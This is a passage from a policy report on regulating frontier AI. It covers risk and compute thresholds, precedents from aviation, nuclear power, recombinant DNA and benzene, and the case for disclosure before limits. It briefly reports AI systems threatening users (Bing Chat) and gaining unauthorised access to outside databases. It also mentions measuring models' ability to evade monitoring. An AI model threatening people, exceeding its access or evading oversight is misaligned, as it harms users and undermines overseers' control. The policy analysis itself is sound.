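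Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries instead of working out their own. Copying is fairly easy for the risk of death to one person, for which many regulators use a limit of one in a million a year. It is harder for disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so copying other industries gives AI regulators little guidance.

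Sometimes the choice of limit may not matter. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that certain AI abilities would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. That is 120 times the British limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths, and it exceeds the Swiss limit by much more. The comparison is rough, because the experts were considering AI models in general and the whole world, rather than lorries in one country. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, people with very different values could agree that the risk is too high without safeguards.

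Before choosing a level, regulators also have to specify what they are counting. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. If a legislature applied the old figure to the combined risk, it would accidentally make the rule about three times stricter. Regulators also have to specify the time period, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

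It is also unclear what baseline to use when measuring how much risk an AI model adds. If a rival already sells a model that gives attackers the same help, a new one may add almost no risk. But if every company includes its rivals' models in the baseline, and perhaps also the models it expects them to release next, each can find that its own model adds little while the total risk keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

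### Using a number that nobody trusts

Despite these difficulties, the main argument for a risk threshold is that it directly limits the harm people care about. A capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or allow far more danger from hacking than from biology without anyone noticing. If a company expresses both dangers as expected deaths or damage, it can see where further spending on safety would do the most good. A risk threshold also ties the company's risk estimate to a decision, so the company can't simply ignore the estimate.

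Enforcement would be expensive because officials would have to check each company's estimate and perhaps produce their own. Critics also object that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that its makers can't foresee or be responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept this but reply that legislators can limit which harms count. They think the case for a threshold is strongest where a single event could do enormous damage and no other company between the developer and the harm could be held responsible.

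One proposal is to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. In an invented example, the limit is 0.01 extra attacks a year and there are ten attempts a year, so a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate. If guiding a novice through the hardest step might add that much, that ability becomes the capability threshold.

The uncertainty remains. If there are actually 10,000 would-be attackers, the model may add only 0.01 percentage points, and the capability threshold should be much lower. But people can argue about that before a finished product is awaiting release, and the company doesn't have to repeat the whole estimate for every model. Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears slightly too loose if it has good reasons, such as large benefits. They would also allow softer consequences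 than a ban when an estimate is above the limit. The company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or run further tests with outside experts.

European rules require more explanation than the American state laws do, but they also let developers set the risk levels. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They may add risk estimates to the tiers.

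### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold picks out the right models only while computation is a reasonable guide to ability, and that link has weakened.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold for "frontier models" at 10^26 operations, so some of the most capable models in the world apparently do not qualify.

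The gap doesn't seem to come from a difference in counting. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification of a model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages of training, citing a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic.

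Anthropic could still be covered by the law, because training a single model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer. "Most" allows exceptions, and a commenter replying to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's largest models do exceed that threshold. But SB 53 requires model reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic may have no duty under the act to publish reports for its other models, however capable they are.

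Other developers still use far more compute. Our World in Data, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest figure for any model. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so outsiders often can't tell which models a compute threshold covers unless the developer tells them.

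Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the usual view was that about 99% of the computation went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put the share of the later stages at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many much larger ones at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed that month.

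The computation a model uses to answer questions doesn't count as training. The law also considers each model in a system separately, even though a hundred small models working together could be more dangerous than one large one, and each might be below the threshold.

Measuring pretraining more directly doesn't solve the problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But loss can stay nearly the same while ability rises. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower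 loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can't be compared exactly, because the companies measure loss on different data and the capability tests used different settings. Still, the Sonnet figures make a limit based on loss alone hard to justify. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might cause its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models' capabilities with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. This approach is probably closer to what matters, but it brings back all the difficulties of testing.

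A compute threshold can also become too broad. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that rate, it rises tenfold in about 19 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest models today will soon cover many ordinary ones.

### Counting operations is harder than it looks

It is also unclear which operations count toward the 10^26 threshold in SB 53. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate its training data. The model exceeds the threshold only if both amounts count. The law's description of what to count doesn't mention synthetic data, so a lawyer could argue either way.

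Ball and Ramakrishnan raise more questions of this kind. A training run may crash and restart from an earlier point, and someone must decide whether to count the repeated work. A future model might keep learning while people use it, so its total would keep growing. Or a developer could use a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then train a powerful successor that stays below it. Legislators could answer all these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their training just under the threshold.

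Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and could give richer ones an advantage. Leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens the objection, since many models at or near the frontier are well below 10^27, but a threshold of 10^25 would still apply to some developers with little money.

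California's yearly review could change the definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, its recommendations should keep the law aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier. Neither criterion is based on computation, so the department could recommend a different measure.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's size to decide whether the law applies to it. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computation.

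A threshold based on company spending should need less frequent updating, because spending by large companies changes more slowly than training methods. A small company would know the law doesn't apply to it. The law could also address dangers that aren't tied to a single model, such as a thief stealing an important training method or a saboteur getting a job on the security team. Banking and insurance regulators often regulate the firm as a whole, because its products change quickly and a safe product can become risky when the firm is badly run.

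Ball and Ramakrishnan considered basing coverage on dangerous capabilities instead, but saw that this would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, since finding one would bring a developer under the law. A spending threshold avoids this because it doesn't depend on what a developer knows about its models.

SB 53 already partly implements the idea through its revenue threshold, but it also has a compute threshold, so the problems with counting compute remain. SB 27, one of the bills that California legislators introduced in December 2026, relies less on computation. It would cover companies that spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Sacks's complaint about small developers hardly applies to this test,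 because they don't spend $1 billion a year.

A company-based test would still miss a developer that reached dangerous capabilities cheaply. If training methods keep improving, a team with $100 million might eventually build what only the largest companies can build now. California's legislators accepted in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced by ETO AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

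## Have other fields set limits before they understood the danger?

Regulators in older fields often set limits before they could estimate the risk well. Some people think limits on AI have to wait, because nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to tell whether a model like Heron would meet a numerical limit on risk. But the early limits in older fields mostly restricted things an inspector could check, such as the equipment in a laboratory or the amount of a chemical in the air. Limits on the probability of a disaster tended to come later, and regulators rarely decided a case on such a number alone.

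Limits were also delayed for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They note that several dangerous industries got risk limits surprisingly late, often only after an accident had harmed the public. For example, the United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed.

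### Aviation: a limit worked out from accident rates

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 1982. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours.
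2. Roughly 10% of them came from hazards in the aircraft's own systems. Such hazards should therefore cause a severe accident no more than once in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 different failure conditions that could destroy it. Sharing the allowance equally gives each condition one occurrence per billion hours.

In figures, 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight-hour.

Regulators could observe the accident rate, but the 10% was a rough estimate, and they assumed the 100 because analysing every hazard together was impractical. If a design had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause an accident every million hours, which is the rate for all causes that the British started with.

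So aviation regulators had data, but they also guessed. They could do so because the number was never the only safeguard. The US regulation requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and forbids a design in which a single failure could cause one. The billion-hour figure appears only in guidance, as one way to show compliance. The FAA can accept a calculated failure rate up to about three times the limit, but it won't accept even a rate below the limit if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Less severe failures may be more frequent, so one that could kill a few passengers may happen about once in 10 million hours.

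The FAA doesn't ask for a probability where nobody can calculate one. Emergency evacuations vary too much for that, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for much of the evacuation equipment. Engineers also can't test every state of a complex computerised system, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. This approach is probably a better precedent for AI than the FAA's well-known probability limit, because AI models are also too complex to test exhaustively.

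The number itself hasn't changed since Concorde, because the FAA considers the resulting safety record acceptable. The trade magazine Vertical reported that European regulators even planned to apply the same number to electric air taxis flying over cities, a new kind of aircraft with no long accident record.

### Nuclear power: design rules first, risk goals later

American officials regulated nuclear reactors for about two decades before anyone had a method for calculating the risk of a serious accident. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required features such as containment buildings to protect the public. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that officials did not directly address how safe was safe enough. The first full risk study of American reactors came out in 1975.

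The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be more explicit about acceptable risk, but proposals varied widely. An industry association suggested that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to anyone's yearly risk of death. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million.

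In 1986 the NRC settled on goals that compare a reactor with risks people already bear:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, a plant may add up to 1 in 2 million to that risk. The NRC set the limit at 0.1% of the risk from other accidents because it thought people living nearby would have no special reason to worry about so small an addition. It also said that a risk above this level wouldn't necessarily be significant. The choice was therefore a judgment about what people should accept, and regulators could make it without knowing how risky any plant was.

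Finding out whether a plant met the goals was much harder. In 1983 the NRC began a two-year trial of an early version of the goals, without using them in licensing. Staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how they treated uncertainty. In 1990 the commissioners decided that estimates of whether a plant met the goals were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Staff would use the goals mainly to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, rather than whether to license a particular plant.

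The same caution applied to a simpler benchmark, that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Behrens and Özcan write that American operators must demonstrate that they meet it, but the NRC's history contradicts this. Elsewhere, the NRC notes that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", although it influenced later decisions.

The core-damage benchmark is 100,000 times larger than aviation's one in a billion, but it applies to a year of operation rather than an hour of flight. Suppose an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit. It would have about three catastrophic failures in 10,000 years, compared with one case of core damage for a reactor at its benchmark, so the aviation limit is looser per machine. The harm differs too, since a damaged reactor core may kill nobody. Anyone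 who borrows a limit for AI from another industry would have to convert it in this way first.

There were good reasons not to rely on the estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry's risk studies, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the original studies, the estimated chance of an accident was about 13 times higher at the newer plant, Watts Bar, than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was only twice as high.

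In 1986 the NRC also proposed a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material, a term it hadn't defined, should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Staff spent years trying to define it. In 1993 they reported that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to support, and the commissioners let them stop. A law that limited the chance of an AI "loss of control" to a small number could easily have the same problem.

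### Britain's two levels, and what lasted in America

Britain's Health and Safety Executive explained its levels in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988. It judged 1 in 1,000 a year to be roughly the highest risk of death that any large group of workers should have to tolerate. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000, which was close to the yearly risk of dying on British roads. The lower level of 1 in a million was small compared with the ordinary risks of life.

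These levels also came from comparisons with familiar risks. Behrens and Özcan say British regulators judge each plant individually and rely less on the numbers than on the duty to keep reducing risk until further cuts would cost too much.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is changing the balance between fixed limits and open-ended duties. Its new optional licensing route took effect in April 2026. The route keeps a radiation dose limit of 25 rem near the plant for the standard accidents a reactor must be able to withstand, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). For other accidents, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. In August the NRC asked for comments on its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), which describes approaches its staff would accept.

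This looks a lot like California letting AI developers choose their own thresholds, except that the NRC has to find the measures acceptable before it grants a licence.

In July 2026 the NRC (2026) also proposed to keep its dose limits for workers and the public but replace the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, complained in Fortune (2026) that this duty had created a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases, though they would stay below the public limit of 0.1 rem a year.

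The limits are still based on a model that assumes harm rises in proportion to dose, even at small doses, with no safe level. The NRC reaffirmed that model, according to AIP, which publishes science policy news. If the proposal goes through, the fixed limits will outlast the open-ended duty, even though scientists still argue about the model behind them.

### Recombinant DNA: limits on a danger nobody had seen

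Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy it. In 1974, when the technique had not harmed anyone, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on the most worrying experiments. One fear was that bacteria able to live in the human gut might carry genes from tumour viruses out of the laboratory.

Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* in June 1976. The committee that drafted them admitted that it could only guess at the hazards because most of the data it needed didn't exist.

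It dealt with this by ranking experiments according to the harm they might plausibly do and requiring stronger containment for the more worrying ones. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary well-run laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Work with the gut bacterium *E. coli* also had three levels of biological containment. At the middle level, researchers had to use a weakened strain in which no more than 1 in 100 million cells could preserve the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory.

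That last figure limits something a laboratory can measure. It resembles a risk threshold but doesn't limit the probability of an epidemic, which nobody could have estimated. Cloning random pieces of primate DNA required either a P4 laboratory with the weakened strain or a P3 laboratory with a more thoroughly tested one. The committee worried more about primate DNA because it was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people.

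The guidelines also barred cultures of more than about 10 litres for DNA known to make harmful products, since larger volumes are harder to contain. The committee could make exceptions for socially valuable work. The guidelines banned a few things altogether, including cloning the genes for powerful toxins and deliberately releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA.

Researchers with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their grants. Private companies could ignore them, though many promised to comply. Congress considered bills to cover everyone but didn't pass one.

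Then the evidence improved, and it was mostly reassuring. Experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Researchers led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested one of the feared scenarios directly in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself.

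NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978. From January 1980 it allowed most experiments with the standard strain at the lowest level of containment. By 1982 it had dropped the outright bans, and Americans could soon buy insulin made by bacteria in vats much larger than 10 litres.

This is the best precedent for provisional limits on AI. Scientists accepted restrictions without proof of harm, kept most of their research going, and removed restrictions as they learned more. But some thought the precautions had been a waste, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the whole episode as a mistake. The approach was also easier to follow because the danger turned out to be small. If the evidence had got steadily worse, NIH would have had to tighten rules on laboratories that had already invested in the work.

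### Benzene: a limit that a court sent back for evidence

Benzene, an industrial chemical also found in petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited it to 10 parts per million in workplace air, a figure it took from an existing consensus standard. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit to 1 part per million.

Most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA argued that nobody had established a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so it should set the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve. It didn't calculate how many deaths the new limit would prevent.

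The Supreme Court struck down the stricter limit in July 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the lead opinion for four of the five. He held that OSHA first had to show that exposure under the old limit posed a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well be significant, while a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not.

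That left OSHA to use its own judgment across a millionfold range. Stevens also wrote that the agency didn't need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling would leave workers unprotected when scientists couldn't yet estimate the risk.

OSHA then did the calculation. In 1987 it estimated that 45 years of work at 10 parts per million, the old limit, would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that the same period at 1 part per million would cause about 10. The risk at the old limit was almost a hundred times higher than the one Stevens had given as an example of a risk that might be significant. OSHA restored the limit of 1 part per million nine years after first choosing it.

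The delay probably led to deaths. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that workers' exposure above the stricter limit during those years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

The ruling also slowed updates to other limits. In 1989, OSHA tried to revise its limits for several hundred substances at once, but a federal appeals court struck down all the changes in 1992, partly because the agency hadn't shown a significant risk for each substance. Many American workplace limits still date from 1971.

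People who think AI limits must wait for evidence can reasonably cite this case, but it has less force than it may seem to because the Court was interpreting one workplace safety law. If a legislature wrote a limit on AI capabilities into a statute, no agency would first have to find a significant risk, as the workplace law required. A vague statute that tells an agency to make AI "safe" is more open to challenge, because a court might demand a risk estimate that nobody can produce. Legislators who want an agency to act on incomplete evidence should probably say so explicitly.

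### What carries over to AI

The British derived their aviation limit from an accident rate. AI has no equivalent rate, so a limit for AI couldn't be calculated the same way. Legislators could still copy the NRC and require that AI add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of dying in an epidemic, but they would have trouble telling whether a model met that target.

Deliberate misuse makes this worse. The aviation and nuclear calculations mainly cover equipment failures and human error. When the NRC tried out its safety goals in 1983, it left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks, though it still intended to keep them very low. Terrorists who use a model to build a weapon are much more like saboteurs than a failed pump. For misuse, the nuclear precedent therefore supports strict security rules more than a numerical limit on the risk.

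Aircraft and reactors also change slowly. An airliner can stay in service for decades, so engineers can learn from its failures and correct their estimates. AI developers may replace a model within months, before anyone has learned much about how it fails. Recombinant DNA is a better comparison here, since the methods were new and changing fast. NIH handled this by writing rules for broad classes of experiment instead of estimating the risk of each one. Rules for classes of AI capability could work similarly.

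Regulators' access matters at least as much as the science. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA before its design can carry passengers, and a reactor's owner needs a licence from the NRC. NIH could withhold grants. California's transparency law gives officials no comparable power over the release of a model. If the state added only a risk limit to that law, the limit would depend heavily on each company's own calculations, which can change considerably, judging by the figures for Watts Bar and Sequoyah.

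Containment may not carry over from the DNA case to AI models whose weights are published. Researchers could keep dangerous bacteria in a sealed room and destroy them after the experiment. A company can do something similar with a model it uses only for testing, as long as nobody steals it, but once it publishes the model's weights, it can't get every copy back. That is a reason to place a provisional limit on release and apply looser rules to research.

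The four cases don't support the fear that an early limit will always stay too strict. NIH loosened its DNA rules within three years, while OSHA eventually tightened its benzene limit. The aviation number stayed the same, and the NRC's health goals have lasted without becoming licensing requirements. The DNA rules were easy to correct because NIH could rewrite them itself as experimental results came in, while OSHA had to go through a long rulemaking and defend the result in court. An AI limit that only a legislature can change would be slower to correct than the DNA rules, whether it was too strict or too loose.

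## When is it better to require disclosure first and set limits later?

Legislatures are slow to correct a limit once it is in statute, so they have a good reason to learn more before setting one. California followed this reasoning in SB 53, according to Brookings' guide to the law, *What is California's AI safety law?*. The state chose to require disclosure rather than restrict capabilities because it believed disclosure would supply the information later policy needs. Whether requiring disclosure first makes sense depends on what officials would learn from it and what might go wrong in the meantime.

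### The evidence dilemma

People who favour disclosure first usually start from the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early on thin evidence and acting too late. The phrase comes from an international report on AI safety by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts warned that if capabilities jump suddenly, a government that has waited may be unable to reduce the risk at all. Bommasani and colleagues built on the evidence dilemma in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

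The dilemma is worst for the dangers that the transparency laws cover. When the California Report came out in June 2025, clear evidence already showed that AI was contributing to scams and privacy violations. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still unclear. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought they could cause large-scale harm within months.

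Some of that uncertainty has gone. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Singer and colleagues write that once hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The dilemma doesn't by itself favour disclosure. A legislature can act too early or too late, and one that passes only a transparency law accepts the risk of acting too late. To justify that risk, supporters of disclosure have to show that officials will learn something by waiting and that the delay won't do too much harm.

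### Will disclosure produce the evidence?

Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting largely because these would generate evidence. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, made a similar case. Views differ on whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks, so published safety frameworks and test results would help policymakers decide whether further regulation is needed.

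The imaginary model Heron can help a trained biologist with one difficult step in making a virus. Today an official probably couldn't say how much that step matters. After a year of model reports, the official might know how well several rival models did on the same step and which safeguards had failed in testing. That would be enough to draft a capability limit that names the step, instead of a vague ban on "dangerous" models.

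Disclosure also appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. In October 2024, soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, two authors who disagree on much else proposed four transparency measures in FAI's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development*. Under one measure, the public would learn when a developer first observes a major new capability, but not how the developer achieved it. That could give officials more time than California's law, which requires a model report only on release.

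One objection to requiring disclosure first is that serious harm may occur before regulators learn enough to set limits. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after nine successful launches. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings. But they were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even if every launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about one time in twenty.

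Catastrophic AI risks are a harder case because the events are rarer. If a model causes one extra terrorist attack every fifty years on average, there is a 98% chance that it causes none in its first year. An empty incident log therefore provides almost no evidence that the model is safe. Officials would have to learn mostly from tests and near misses, but California's legislators did not require companies to report most near misses.

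For this reason, some people want models checked before public release. *Check Before Launch*, an August 2026 proposal from the think tank Third Way, would give this job to a government body or a new kind of private auditor. Officials would then learn from the model itself rather than from what happens to the people exposed to it.

Someone also has to read and understand what companies disclose. In an abstract in Solum (2026), *Sornaraja on Transparency without Capacity*, the legal scholar Divya Sornaraja argues that a transparency right can become a "paper-right", which exists in the statute but does nothing in practice. Sornaraja is writing about emerging-market states that might copy the European Union's rules for online platforms, and California is far better equipped than most of them. But Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53, say California still needs to strengthen its capacity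 to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Using what developers know

Frontier developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. An official who sets a limit without that knowledge may be guessing at something the company's staff learned months ago. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify what the companies claim.

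But companies also have reasons to keep bad news to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues criticize Microsoft for fixing the problems without publishing a report on what had caused them. They also quote ordinary legal advice to companies that an engineer who describes a design hazard in an email may be creating evidence for the other side in a future lawsuit.

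This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, but it also exposes a weakness. A company that must publish what it knows can choose to learn less. California makes large developers describe how they assess risk but doesn't tell them which tests to run, so a company can test less thoroughly for problems it would rather not find.

Casper and colleagues list 15 duties meant to produce evidence, and two of them would make it harder for a company to skip tests. One would have independent outsiders assess models too, and the other would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its rivals. A company that skipped a test everyone else ran would then have to explain why. California's law contains neither duty, though it has several others from the list, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

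The California Report's historical examples also support requiring disclosure first. In the tobacco and oil industries, much of the evidence that lawmakers were waiting for already existed in company files. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. One tobacco executive said, "Doubt is our product". ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

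Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies may not share those motives. But they conclude that transparency alone is insufficient and that someone independent has to check, because a company can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. People cite their report in favour of requiring disclosure first, and it does support that, but it also recommends independent verification. California's legislators kept the disclosure and dropped the outside audits.

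### Avoiding a bad measure in law

A limit depends on a way of measuring something, and that method may stop working. Anthropic's 2025 proposal called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because model evaluation methods go out of date within months. John Bailey's report for AEI bases its argument on the same concern.

When a rule uses a proxy for what lawmakers care about, careless drafting or a change in technology can make the proxy inaccurate. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) call this the "governance misspecification problem". People can also undermine the proxy on purpose. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so many people split large transactions into several small ones. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that developers would be just as creative in counting their computation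 if strict rules depended on it.

A transparency law still needs a threshold to determine its scope, and 10^26 operations already looks like a poor one, but a mistake does less harm than it would in a ban. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which restricts what developers may do with AI systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. A process rule such as a transparency law creates some unnecessary paperwork if it covers the wrong company, whereas a ban on the wrong model may deprive the public of a useful product.

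That argument works well when a law covers too much, but less well when it covers too little. California may have no legal right to reports on most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. If so, the law is failing to collect evidence about some of the models that a future limit would have to cover.

The internet's designers built the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself across the network and compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Policymakers kept dealing with incidents one by one, and the underlying weaknesses carried over into the commercial internet.

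One could read this as a warning against fixing any design too early. Bommasani and colleagues instead conclude that safety is easiest to build in at the start and that the opportunity to do so may not last. Both readings are reasonable, but if early choices tend to persist, a law that requires only disclosure can persist too.

### Will "later" ever arrive?

Another argument for disclosure first is that safety practice is still improving. The Carnegie Endowment described SB 53 in October 2025 as a flexible framework that companies could fill in as they worked out best practices. Anthropic argued that such a law would standardise the leading companies' existing practices "without setting them in stone". It would also stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful, which is probably the most valuable thing a law adds to voluntary promises.

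But the laws of California, New York and Illinois don't specify when to move from disclosure to limits, or what evidence would be enough, so a legislature can keep postponing the decision. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball, who has written a lot about AI transparency, proposed a federal law with permanent transparency duties and a "learning period" that would end automatically after three years. An expiry date forces people to debate what comes next, although it doesn't commit anyone to a limit.

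Congress could also stop the states from acting on what they learn. Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but concludes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the bill would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state AI laws. If Congress required disclosure and barred states from going further, California might learn that a capability was dangerous and have no power to restrict it.

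A practical argument for disclosure is that it can pass. CSIS found that the heaviest approaches to frontier AI had failed to gain support in the states while more moderate ones became law. A modest law in force does more good than a strict one that a governor vetoed. Still, the companies and trade groups that opposed limits in 2024 and 2025 will presumably oppose them again, and they may cite the transparency law as proof that the state has already dealt with the problem.

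Opinion can change quickly, though. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed disclosure as an interim step. By June 2026, it said that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). It warned that waiting for perfect policy means having none at a critical time. That is a large change in eleven months for a company that such rules would bind, but Anthropic listed several ways to block a release without choosing one, and said governments could begin with something lighter.

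### When the demand for evidence gets in the way

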